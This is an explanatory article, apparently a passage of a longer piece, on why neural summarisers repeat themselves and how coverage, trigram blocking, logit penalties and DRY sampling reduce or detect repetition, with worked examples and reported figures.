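# Repetition in neural abstractive summarisation, and whether it can be detected and filtered automatically

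## How neural summarisers write, and the ways they repeat themselves

Automatic summarisation shortens a text while keeping its main information. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, while abstractive systems write new ones. Since the mid-2010s, most abstractive systems have been neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). Engineers tune these parameters on large collections of documents paired with human-written summaries.

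Neural summarisers write fluently, but they sometimes repeat themselves. *Get To The Point*, by See, Liu and Manning (2017), named repetition and factual errors as the two main shortcomings of the systems of its day. Newer models still repeat themselves; *Circular Reasoning* (2026) studies self-sustaining loops in large reasoning models. Repetition ought to be easier to catch automatically than a factual error, because a program can count repeated words without understanding the document. A system could write a summary, check it, and withhold it if the check fails, which researchers usually call abstaining. How well that works depends on how the repetition arises and what form it takes.

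### From document to summary

The classic design, used in the network of See and colleagues, has an encoder and a decoder. A program first splits the article into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The encoder reads the tokens in order and produces for each token i a list of numbers, the hidden state h_i, which represents that token in its context. The decoder then writes the summary one token at a time. At each step it receives the token it has just written, updates its own state, and compares that state with each of the encoder's hidden states. The comparison gives each source token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights a_i that add up to 1. The decoder uses these weights, called the attention, to compute a weighted sum of the encoder's states (Σ a_i h_i). It uses this sum and its own state to calculate a probability for every word in its vocabulary,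 which contains 50,000 words in See and colleagues' network. The decoder adds one word to the summary and repeats these steps until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

See and colleagues illustrate attention with a football report. The decoder can attend to "victorious" and "win" in the source article to produce "beat" in the summary "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", even though "beat" does not appear there.

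This cycle keeps no explicit record of which source words the decoder has already attended to, so the decoder can return to a passage and summarise it twice. Coverage, the remedy that See and colleagues proposed, adds such a record. Training alone doesn't fix the problem, because it only pushes the network to give a high probability to the next word of a human summary. During training the decoder receives the human's previous word as input, but in use it receives its own. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argue that small errors therefore accumulate as a text grows, and that an objective based only on the next token does nothing to prevent this.

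The network of See and colleagues was recurrent, so it processed tokens in order. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, which relies on attention throughout. Every source token attends to every other, and the decoder attends to the whole source and to everything it has written so far. Saleh and Kannan (2022), in *Auto-generated Summaries in Google Docs*, credit this self-attention with better modelling of long documents. Self-attention also gives the decoder direct access to its earlier phrases, and Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs.

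### Choosing the next token

The network only supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. For example, if the summary so far reads "The mayor", the model might give "resigned" a probability of 0.60 of being the next word, "quit" 0.25, "left" 0.10, and all other words 0.05 combined.

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, here "resigned".
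- Beam search carries several partial texts forward at once. With a beam of four, it extends each of the four by every possible next token, scores the results, and keeps the best four. It can pass over the likeliest next word if a different one leads to a likelier sentence.
- Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Thousands of improbable words add up to a real chance of a bad one, so designers usually cut the list first. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens: with k = 2, "resigned" now has 0.71 and "quit" 0.29. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold p: with p = 0.9, all three verbs stay in. A "temperature" below 1 tilts the odds further towards the favourites.

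The choice of decoding method greatly affects repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 Large write 5,000 continuations of web texts, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding made 73.66% of the texts repetitive, compared with 28.94% for beam search with a beam width of 16. Wider beams had even lower rates, largely because they produced shorter texts. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 had a rate of 0.36%, close to the 0.28% for human writing.

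These percentages come from GPT-2 continuing texts freely, so they shouldn't be applied to summaries. Holtzman and colleagues expect less repetition in summarisation, because the source document narrows what can come next. But they also note that summarisers usually use beam search, which searches for the high-probability text in which loops occur.

### The models, the news datasets and ROUGE

Early neural summarisers were recurrent networks that learned from document–summary pairs alone. The one in *Get To The Point* had about 21 million parameters. Their successors were Transformers with two stages of training: pre-training on huge amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tuning on summaries. Three of these come up constantly in work on repetition:

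- BART, which Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, pre-trained by damaging text (masking stretches of it, shuffling its sentences) and having the network restore the original.
- T5, from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which treats every language task as turning one text into another and learned by filling in missing stretches. Its largest version has 11 billion parameters.
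- PEGASUS, for which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, removed whole sentences that looked important from a document and had the network write them from what was left. That is already close to summarising. The large version has 568 million parameters.

Large language models such as GPT-4 and Llama mostly have no separate encoder. They write the summary as a continuation of the document's text. Zhang and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which a language model produced summaries when prompted with "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"). The summaries were poor, but the model needed no fine-tuning.

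Two collections of English news are the standard test beds. CNN/DailyMail has about 312,000 articles averaging 781 tokens, with summaries of three or four sentences averaging 56 tokens. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries of about 23 words. XSum summaries depart further from the source, with 83% of their two-word sequences absent from the article, compared with about 54% in CNN/DailyMail. CNN/DailyMail is more useful for studying repetition within a summary, since See and colleagues found the problem especially pronounced in text of several sentences.

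Researchers score the output with ROUGE, a set of measures from *ROUGE* (2004) that count overlap with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "The mayor quit today" and the system wrote "The mayor resigned today", three of the four words and one of the three word pairs match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75 and ROUGE-2 is 0.33. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100. On CNN/DailyMail, taking the first three sentences of the article scores 40.34 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.53 for the best system of See and colleagues and 44.16 for BART.

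ROUGE is known to give low scores to good summaries that are worded differently from the reference. See and colleagues give the example of an article whose reference summary is about a CNN investigation of a smuggling ring. "Smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a good alternative, but it scores zero. ROUGE also can't distinguish repetition from other irrelevant text. Writing the mayor's sentence twice lowers ROUGE-1 from 0.75 to 0.50, but adding any four irrelevant words would lower it by the same amount. ROUGE can't serve as a filter either, because it needs a human reference, which a working system doesn't have for a new document.

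### Kinds of repetition

The simplest failure is a repeated word. Nair and Singh (2021), in *On Reducing Repetition in Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small Transformer on CNN/DailyMail. The model's summary of a report about a boy mauled by a dog lists "eye socket, jaw, jaw, jaw" among the injuries and goes on repeating "jaw".

Summarisers sometimes repeat all or most of a sentence. Without coverage, See and colleagues' network summarised a tennis report in two sentences that both end with Andy Murray "getting a scare from 21 year-old austrian dominic thiem".

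A loop is repetition that keeps itself going. Nair and Singh's model, when summarising a court case, repeated "the middle of" about a dozen times before breaking off with "the year". Many loops stop only when the summary reaches its length limit.

A model can also restate one fact in slightly different words. Holtzman and colleagues quote a GPT-2 continuation of a news sentence about stranded whales. It states that the number of strandings has risen by more than 50 per cent, adds in the same sentence that the number is increasing by more than 50 per cent, and then repeats the claim with the words reordered.

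Stock phrases are harder to notice because the repetition shows only when many summaries are compared. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, found "click here for all the latest transfer news" in 73 of 11,490 summaries by a PEGASUS model. The line looks natural enough under a single football story. A reader can see the other kinds of repetition described here in a single summary, but a program may miss them because a restated fact may repeat few word sequences exactly, or none.

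Plenty of repetition is legitimate. Names and ordinary words recur. In the Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already appeared within the preceding 128. Calculations and lists repeat a template with one value changed, so the loop detector in *Circular Reasoning* ignores loops of numbers. Some genres are also formulaic. Salkar and colleagues found that 99% of human-written abstracts in a collection of scientific papers shared a sequence of at least four words with another abstract.

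De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, offer a usable test for telling the two apart, which is whether deleting every occurrence but the first loses information that the task needs. They had a language model apply this test to long chatbot responses, then had people review its verdicts. The reviewers overturned 17 of 1,017 findings of looping, mostly because the text was an enumeration or a search that was still making progress. Summaries contain few brute-force searches, so confusion with searches should be rarer there, but lists of names, scores and dates could still be mistaken for looping.

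### Two cheap measures

Welleck and colleagues defined the most common count of repetition, seq-rep-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams ÷ number of all n-grams).

The usual choice is n = 4. "The mayor resigned today" is a single 4-gram and scores 0. Repeating the sentence gives eight words and five 4-grams: the sentence itself, three that straddle the join, and the sentence again. Four of the five are distinct, so the score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. A third copy adds four more 4-grams, all of which have already appeared, so the score rises to 5/9, or about 0.56. Ten copies score 0.89.

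The surrounding text in a real summary lowers the score. If a summary has four sentences of 14 words and the last copies the first, 11 of its 53 4-grams are repeats and it scores only 0.21, although any reader would notice the repetition. Short stutters, such as "jaws" three times in a row, add nothing to the score because they contain no repeated 4-gram. A reworded fact can also score 0. So can a stock phrase that recurs across summaries, because the score is calculated on one text at a time. Salkar and colleagues use a separate self-repetition score to compare summaries with one another.

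Welleck and colleagues measured a repetition rate of 0.006 on human text and 0.442 on the greedy output of a conventionally trained language model. One of their examples, in which a pilot says "We're going to crash" over and over, scores 0.787. Nair and Singh's baseline summariser averaged 0.242 on CNN/DailyMail. That system was weak, with a ROUGE-1 of 21.25, about half what the article's first three sentences would score, so its repetition rate is little evidence of how much BART or PEGASUS repeat themselves.

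File compression provides a second, simple measure of repetition. The tool gzip replaces a string that has occurred before with a pointer to the earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) joins 500 CNN/DailyMail summaries at a time into one file and divides its original size by its compressed size. The ratio is 2.28 for human summaries, 2.36 for GPT-4's and 2.72 for those of a model called StableLM. Because the summaries are joined, the ratio reflects both repetition within a summary and phrases that several summaries share.

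Length distorts the ratio badly. The news articles score 2.62 in full but 2.37 for their first three sentences, although the same journalists wrote both. StableLM's summaries were the longest, at 133 words against 52 for the human ones, and length may account for much of their apparent repetitiveness. Thresholds also can't be reused across papers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) inverts the ratio, dividing compressed size by original size, so a low value indicates repetition. By that measure it found machine text slightly less compressible than human text (0.587 against 0.541), whereas *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), which compared texts of similar length, found machine text more compressible. These differences are too small and inconsistent to filter on. Runaway loops are much easier to filter, because one sentence repeated fifty times compresses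 far better than any normal prose.

### Measuring a detector's errors

Either measure becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and flags every output beyond it. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty. When faults are rare, a detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision.

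De Negri and colleagues found that 3.2% of the responses of one model, Apertus, fell into loops on the kinds of prompt they had also used to train detectors, and 0.2% did on two other sources of prompts. Among 10,000 responses at the higher rate, a detector that caught every loop but had a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 320 loops and 484 sound responses, a precision of 40%. At the lower rate, it would flag 20 loops and 499 sound responses, a precision of 4%, and a product that withheld everything flagged would discard about 25 good outputs for each bad one. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a misleading measure here because a detector that never flagged anything would be 96.8% accurate at the higher rate and 99.8% accurate at the lower.

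Many papers instead report AUROC, which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty output higher than a random sound one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. If two faulty summaries have seq-rep-4 scores of 0.56 and 0.20, and two sound ones have 0.25 and 0, the faulty summary scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not depend on how rare faulty outputs are, because it always compares one faulty output with one sound one. The imaginary detector above would have an AUROC of at least 0.95 in both settings, even though its precision would be 40% in one and 4% in the other.

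## Repeated sentences in a 2017 news summariser, and the coverage remedy

*Get To The Point* made repetition a familiar problem in summarisation. See and colleagues proposed a separate remedy for each of the ordinary attention network's two main faults, factual errors and repetition.

The facts came first. Given a report on Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria, the ordinary network wrote a placeholder instead of his name, which was not in its vocabulary. It also turned his hope of thwarting criminals into a plan to "destabilize nigeria's economy". The pointer-generator network avoids such errors by letting the decoder copy words from the article. At each step it calculates a number between 0 and 1, p_gen, and gives each word w the probability

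P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on the places where w occurs in the source).

Suppose p_gen is 0.2 and the article's mentions of "Buhari" receive 0.6 of the attention. The name then has a probability of (1 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.48, even though its vocabulary probability is zero. When the trained network wrote summaries, p_gen averaged 0.17, so it mostly copied.

Copying fixed the names but not the repetition. The new summary of the Buhari report has two sentences in a row that end "in the northeast part of nigeria". The first is also wrong, because it connects the northeast with corruption, while the article connects it with violence.

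### How much the network repeated

See and colleagues show the share of duplicated n-grams and sentences in a bar chart without printed values. The summaries contain many duplicates without coverage, and about as few as human summaries with it. Later papers on similar networks trained on CNN/DailyMail give figures. *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (2018) retrained the pointer-generator without coverage. *Point-less* (Boutkan, Rau and colleagues, 2019) trained a variant that calculates four sets of attention weights at once. *Reducing repetition in convolutional abstractive summarization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) added coverage to a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words in windows. It also measured repetition in the human summaries.

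| Summaries | Repeated trigrams | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human (Liu and colleagues) | 0.43% | 3.98%* |
| Pointer-generator, no coverage (*Closed-Book Training*) | 13.20% | 8.39% |
| Four-attention variant, no coverage (Boutkan and colleagues) | 19% | 2% |
| The same with coverage | 6% | under 0.5% |
| Convolutional network, no coverage (Liu and colleagues) | 32.62% | 49.45%* |
| The same with coverage | 12.95% | 14.52%* |

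\* Counts sentences as repeated if they share any trigram.

The repetition rates vary a lot between implementations, and the sentence figures use different definitions, so none of them is a fixed property of the design. Even so, the networks repeat themselves far more than human writers do. Coverage removed roughly two thirds of the repeated trigrams from one network's output and three fifths from the other's. That is a big improvement, but less than the near-complete elimination that See and colleagues describe.

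In their own tests, coverage raised ROUGE-1 from 36.44 to 39.53, ROUGE-2 from 15.66 to 17.28 and ROUGE-L from 33.42 to 36.38. These gains are at best indirect evidence that coverage reduces repetition, because a repetitive summary can score higher on ROUGE than a better one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a summary containing the same pregnancy announcement twice gets a ROUGE-2 of 0.60, while a better summary without the repetition gets 0.52.

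### Why attention might be to blame

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, their plain network summarised a football report in three sentences. The first and third both read "manchester city face aston villa at the etihad stadium on saturday". A map of the attention weights shows that the network attended to the same part of the article when generating these two sentences, and to a different part when generating the middle one.

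The attention map fits the idea that the decoder repeats a sentence because it attends to the same passage again. It doesn't prove this, since a decoder repeating a sentence for some other reason would probably also attend to that passage again. Changing the attention reduces the repetition, which is better evidence.

Attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *Closed-Book Training* added a second decoder without attention, which had to write the summary from the encoder's final memory alone. This decoder was used only in training, to push the encoder to store more of the important content. Even without coverage, repeated trigrams fell from 13.20% to 9.66% and repeated sentences from 8.39% to 6.72%.

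### Coverage, step by step

See and colleagues adapted coverage from machine translation, and their version works as follows:

1. Before each new word, the network adds up the attention that each source word has received at all earlier steps. This total is c_i for source word i, and the list of totals is the coverage vector. It starts at zero everywhere.
2. The network uses c_i as an extra input when it calculates the next attention score for source word i. Training determines how strongly c_i affects the score.
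3. During training, the network pays a penalty for returning to the same places. At each source position it takes the smaller of the current attention and the past coverage, and it adds these up: coverage loss = Σ min(a_i, c_i).

The example source has three words, "Mayor resigned today". The table lists the values in word order and gives two possibilities for the third step.

| Step | Current attention a | Past coverage c | Smaller of the two | Penalty |
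|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3, moving on to "today" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3, returning to "resigned" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.0 |

The total loss is the ordinary loss, −log P(w*), plus the penalty times a weight λ, where w* is the next word of the human summary. If w* has a probability of 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.69. See and colleagues set λ to 1, so the total is 1.09 if attention moves on and 1.69 if it goes back.

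The penalty cannot exceed 1, because the attention weights add up to 1. Source words that the decoder never attends to add nothing to it. This matters for summarisation because a summary must leave out most of the article, whereas a translation should account for nearly every word.

See and colleagues found no discernible reduction in repetition when they supplied the coverage vector without the penalty. Using the penalty from the start of training didn't work well because it interfered with learning to summarise. They therefore first trained the network without coverage, then added it for a final 3,000 iterations. This took about two hours and reduced the coverage loss from about 0.5 to about 0.2. The mechanism added only 512 parameters to a network of about 21 million.

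They also tried temporal attention, which divides the new attention on each source word by the attention it has already received, but found it too destructive. They suspect that giving the attention mechanism its past decisions as input works better than overriding it afterwards.

### Limiting the output words instead

*Cutting-off Redundant Repeating Generations for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (Suzuki and Nagata, 2017) describes a method that keeps count of output words rather than source words. It was tested on headline-length summaries, where repeated words waste limited space. The baseline network summarised one sports story as "china germany germany germany germany and germany at world youth championship".

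Before the decoder starts writing, their method estimates the maximum number of times each vocabulary word should occur in the summary. Each time the decoder writes a word, the method subtracts 1 from that word's remaining allowance. The allowance, capped at 1, scales the word's score. When the allowance reaches zero, the score becomes minus infinity, so the decoder can't choose the word again. If the allowance for "germany" is 1, for example, the word can occur only once. With the method in place, the network wrote "china faces germany at world youth championship".

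ROUGE-1 rose from 34.27 to 36.30 on the Gigaword collection of news headlines, although the method estimated word counts poorly. Of the 15,882 words that occurred exactly once in a reference headline, it gave 7,064 the correct count of one and 7,014 a count of zero. The higher score despite these errors suggests that even a rough limit on repeated words helps when the output is very short. Such a limit would be riskier in a summary of several sentences, where a name may need to recur and a low estimate would block it.

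Removing repetition doesn't make a bad summary good. For a story about an old juniper tree on Plum Island, the ordinary network produced "black women black in black code". The corrected network produced "in plum island of the ancient", which repeats nothing but is still useless, and a filter that checked only for repetition would miss it.

### What coverage costs

For *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark the errors in ten systems' summaries of 150 CNN/DailyMail articles. The annotators found 139 cases of unnecessary duplication from the ordinary attention network, 68 from the pointer-generator and 11 from the pointer-generator with coverage. The first three sentences of the articles themselves contained 17. Copying had mostly reduced repeated words and had almost no effect on repeated sentences, so coverage dealt with the repeated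 sentences for which the network is known.

Coverage also reduced omissions of key points from 286 to 256, but irrelevant additions rose from 117 to 143. Misrepresentations of the source went from 14 to 16, too small a change to mean much. On a 100-point scale that weights errors by severity, the average score improved from 72.55 to 77.80.

More worryingly, adding coverage lowered the average score from 77.54 to 74.07 on articles that the plain pointer-generator had summarised without duplication. Part of the drop may come from the selection, since choosing summaries in which one system avoided an error favours that system. But Huang and colleagues also describe coverage summaries that wrongly combine separate pieces of the article. They suspect that coverage pushes attention steadily forward through the text, which interferes with the choice of content. If they are right, coverage helps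 summaries that would otherwise contain repetition and slightly harms the rest. A system that detected repetition first could apply coverage only where needed.

Coverage also makes the summaries more extractive. When Boutkan and colleagues added it to their four-attention network, the share of 4-grams that did not occur in the article fell from 15.41% to 12.12%. The share in human summaries is 81.94%, so the network copied heavily with or without coverage. Some of the novel 4-grams that were lost may have been errors, because repeated words and badly joined phrases also produce sequences that the article doesn't contain.

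Boutkan and colleagues then kept coverage and added a penalty for copying. In this design, the share of new 4-grams rose to 26.07%, but the share of repeated trigrams also rose, from 6% to 13%.

Coverage looks less worthwhile on XSum, where each summary is one sentence. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, trained a pointer-generator on XSum, and one of its summaries contains the phrase "on the smiler rollercoaster on the smiler rollercoaster". Coverage repaired some summaries with repeated token sequences, but it slightly lowered the ROUGE scores and led to more severe hallucinations (statements the article doesn't support), so Wilber and colleagues left it out. They mention this only briefly when describing their training, and they don't count the hallucinations.

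Narayan and colleagues' XSum results, which *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) reprints, give the pointer-generator a ROUGE-1 of 29.70 without coverage and 28.10 with it. Coverage may lower the score because one-sentence summaries have less room for repetition and more need to keep drawing on the same few facts, which coverage discourages.

### When the article repeats itself

Coverage tracks positions in the source rather than meanings, so when a news article states a fact twice, as often happens, the decoder can repeat the fact without returning to the same place. Liu and colleagues found such repetition even with their own, stricter method, which suppresses attention to any passage that the summary has already used. One article mentioned twice that the footballer Oriol Romeu was on loan at Stuttgart, and the summary repeated this in two nearly identical sentences.

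The network that See and colleagues released with coverage has the same weakness. Wilber and colleagues ran it on an article about the footballer Raheem Sterling, which states twice, in different paragraphs, that he has scored six goals this season. The summary says that "the england international has managed just six goals this season" and then says the same of "sterling".

This also makes attention less useful as a warning signal. A system could add up the overlap between current and past attention as it writes a summary, and flag the summary if the total is high. That might catch the two identical Manchester City sentences, but it could easily miss the Sterling summary, whose repeated fact comes from two separate passages. Comparing the Sterling summary's sentences with each other would work better, because the sentences share the words "has managed just six goals this season".

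### What pretrained models did with coverage

Later summarisers largely dropped coverage. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* built a summariser on BERT, a Transformer encoder pre-trained on ordinary text, and used neither copying nor coverage. It left them out because both add settings to tune, and because a simple rule against writing the same trigram twice already reduced repetition. The model reached a ROUGE-1 of 42.13 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 39.53 for the pointer-generator with coverage.

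Huang and colleagues counted 3 duplications for the BERT-based model and 2 for BART, compared with 11 for the pointer-generator with coverage. They attribute the lower counts to pre-training. That is plausible, but the BERT-based model also used the trigram rule, so its low count doesn't show how much pre-training reduced repetition by itself.

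## Blocking repeated word sequences during generation

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that human summaries of news almost never contain the same trigram twice, so they prevented their decoder from generating one twice. This rule largely replaced coverage in later summarisers. It needs no training and works with any network that generates one token at a time. It is in effect a repetition detector that runs before every word and changes the text instead of flagging the repetition.

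### The trigram rule, step by step

Before beam search extends a partial summary, the program does the following:

1. It takes the last two words of that partial summary.
2. It finds every earlier place where the same two words stand together, and notes which word came next.
3. It sets the probability of each of those words to zero.
4. It continues the search with the words that remain.

The looping court summary from Nair and Singh, whose system did not use the rule, shows how the rule would work. Suppose the summary so far ends "in the middle of the middle". The last two words are "the middle", and "of" followed them the first time, so the rule now forbids "of" and the loop ends after one repetition. A single word can appear three times in a row, because "jaw jaw jaw" is only one trigram, but the rule blocks the fourth "jaw".

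The same steps can damage a good summary. Suppose a medical summary begins "Patients had high levels of tumour necrosis factor" and continues "The drug blocked tumour necrosis". The next word should be "factor", but the rule forbids it. If the sentence stops there, its meaning changes, because tumour necrosis is the death of tumour tissue, whereas tumour necrosis factor is a protein. Beam search may avoid this by switching to a partial summary that says "the protein", but this is not guaranteed. In systems that count word pieces instead of whole words, even a surname split into three pieces could appear only once.

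This problem appears in tests on scientific papers, although those tests used extractive summarisers, which apply the rule by skipping any sentence that shares a trigram with one already chosen. *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching* (2020) reports that blocking helped on CNN/DailyMail, made little difference on two other collections, and greatly lowered scores on medical papers from PubMed. The paper suggests that blocking limits long names to one mention. *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (2021) also warns that the rule can lower scores on scientific papers.

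### What the rule did to news summaries

By 2020 the rule was nearly standard. *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) notes that the best abstractive systems of the time all used it, along with a length adjustment. Han, Lin and Joty (2019), in *Resurrecting Submodularity for Neural Text Generation*, describe it as the usual remedy for the repeated phrases that pre-trained summarisers such as BART still produced.

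Paulus and colleagues did not measure the rule's effect separately, but *A General Contextualized Rewriting Framework for Text Summarization* (2022) did for several later systems. Switching the rule off lowered a BERT-based extractive summariser's ROUGE score by 0.59 points on average, but changed BART's by only about 0.1. BART apparently had much less repetition to remove, although ROUGE is a poor measure of repetition.

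Liu and colleagues tested the blocking rule more directly, adding it to their convolutional network and to a version of that network with their attention filter, a stricter alternative to coverage. Four judges rated 300 summaries from each system on a five-point scale that covered content, coherence, grammar and factual errors.

| Summaries | Repeated words | Repeated word pairs | Repeated trigrams | Readability |
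|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.79% | 2.98% | 0.43% | 5.0* |
| Plain network | 56.25% | 36.55% | 32.62% | 2.95 |
| With coverage | 42.18% | 16.77% | 12.95% | 3.66 |
| With the trigram rule | 31.91% | 3.17% | 0% | 3.62 |
| With the attention filter | 34.98% | 8.16% | 5.11% | 4.42 |
| With the filter and the trigram rule | 32.0% | 2.94% | 0% | 3.75 |

\* Assigned, not judged.

The rule clearly improved the plain network, raising ROUGE-1 from 34.33 to 36.81. But it made the summaries no more readable than coverage did, even though coverage left 13% of trigrams repeated. Adding the rule to the better network lowered readability from 4.42 to 3.75 but raised ROUGE-1 from 36.32 to 37.33, so anyone tuning that system by ROUGE would have kept the rule.

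Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to sentences being interrupted halfway through. In one example, the source article reports the birth of Justin Timberlake's son Silas and mentions that the great-grandfather whose middle name he shares died in 2012. The plain network generated "the couple announced the arrival of their son", then stated twice that they had announced the pregnancy in January. The trigram rule prevents "the couple announced" from occurring again, so the summary omits the pregnancy sentence and instead continues "silas randall timberlake, who died in 2012", wrongly describing the newborn as dead.

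Liu and colleagues' alternative checks each sentence once it is complete. If the sentence shares a run of more than five words with an earlier one, or a run longer than half the shorter of the two, the decoder goes back and writes something else. For the Timberlake article, it produced "they announced the pregnancy in january". Combined with the attention filter, this method scored 4.57 for readability and left 0.74% of trigrams repeated. The same researchers designed both methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but checking whole sentences avoids an obvious fault of the trigram rule.

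A system can also use repetition detection to choose between candidate summaries instead of forbidding words. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) describes a system that applies the trigram rule only within each sentence and keeps every version of the sentence that beam search produces. It then compares all combinations of these versions and picks the one with the fewest repeated n-grams. Five versions of each of four sentences give 5⁴ = 625 summaries to compare. This selection step gave a small further gain in quality.

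### Penalties instead of bans

Programs that run large language models usually offer controls that make repetition less likely without forbidding it. These controls change a token's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. Subtracting d from one token's logit divides its odds by e^d, so subtracting 1 cuts the odds to about a third.

- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has already appeared.
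- A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time the token has appeared.
- A repetition penalty divides the logit of a token that has appeared by a number such as 1.15 if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by that number if it is negative.

The repetition penalty is flawed because its strength depends on the absolute size of the logits. With a setting of 1.3, it lowers a logit of 6 by 1.4. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the model's original probabilities, but the penalty then lowers the same token's logit, now 16, by 3.7. The same setting can therefore be much more severe in one model than in another.

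None of the three methods distinguishes a loop from a word that has to recur. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) raised the repetition penalty to 1.30 on a small Gemma 4 model, and the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". On a programming prompt, 22 of 30 outputs ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. In one error, an invented command, "writable!", replaced the correct "writeln!", which the program had already used. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code, and the largest Gemma 4 model showed no such damage in the programming tests.

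Weak penalties, however, may not end a loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show why for nucleus sampling. With p = 0.9, once the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only candidate left, so the loop is locked. A fixed penalty raises that threshold. Subtracting 1 from the token's logit moves it to about 0.96, and subtracting 3 moves it to about 0.99. Many models become more certain than that after enough repetitions. In tests on eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the repeated passages locked on ten of them.

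### DRY: penalising the continuation of an earlier sequence

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", targets sequences instead of single tokens. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and llama.cpp and other popular programs for running open models now include it. DRY checks whether the end of the text matches an earlier passage. If it does, DRY penalises the token that came next in that passage by

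penalty = λ × b^(n − L),

where n is the number of matching tokens. The usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and L = 2, and matches shorter than L cost nothing. Suppose the text once contained "said the mayor resigned today" and now ends "said the mayor resigned". Four tokens match, so "today" loses 0.8 × 1.75² = 2.45 and its odds fall to about a twelfth. After seven matching tokens the penalty is 13.1, which amounts to a ban in most cases.

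Formatting has to repeat, so DRY stops matching at "sequence breakers", which by default are new lines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It does not penalise the breakers themselves.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested DRY on 16,566 texts by three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts included dialogue, long chats, stories, formatted text and copying, but not summarisation. The main measure, the share of tokens that extended a match of at least four tokens, fell from 0.124 without any control to 0.065 with DRY. It was 0.083 with the repetition penalty, 0.097 with the frequency penalty and 0.112 with the presence penalty. A placebo that disturbed the logits equally often, but at random, left it at 0.121. Blocking repeated runs of four tokens lowered it to 0.043, which is puzzling because such a ban should have brought it to zero.

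In a blind comparison of 600 pairs of texts, annotators judged DRY better than no control at avoiding loops in 48% of cases and worse in 7%. They saw no clear difference in fluency.

Weidmann and colleagues also tested the larger Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Control | Share of tokens extending a match | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 0.065 | 88.4% |
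| N-gram blocking | 0.035 | 81.2% |
| DRY | 0.042 | 92.0% |

Chen and Wang reported less favourable results. DRY lowered accuracy on GSM8K and a harder mathematics test by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. Their version compared the text with the last 4,096 tokens, whereas Weidmann and colleagues used 1,024 in their main tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. On tasks that required copying a given text several times, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

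When a large language model summarises a document, DRY searches the document for matches too, as far back as its window reaches. It may therefore penalise an accurate quotation or a long name copied from the source, even on its first appearance in the summary.

### The blind spot in DRY

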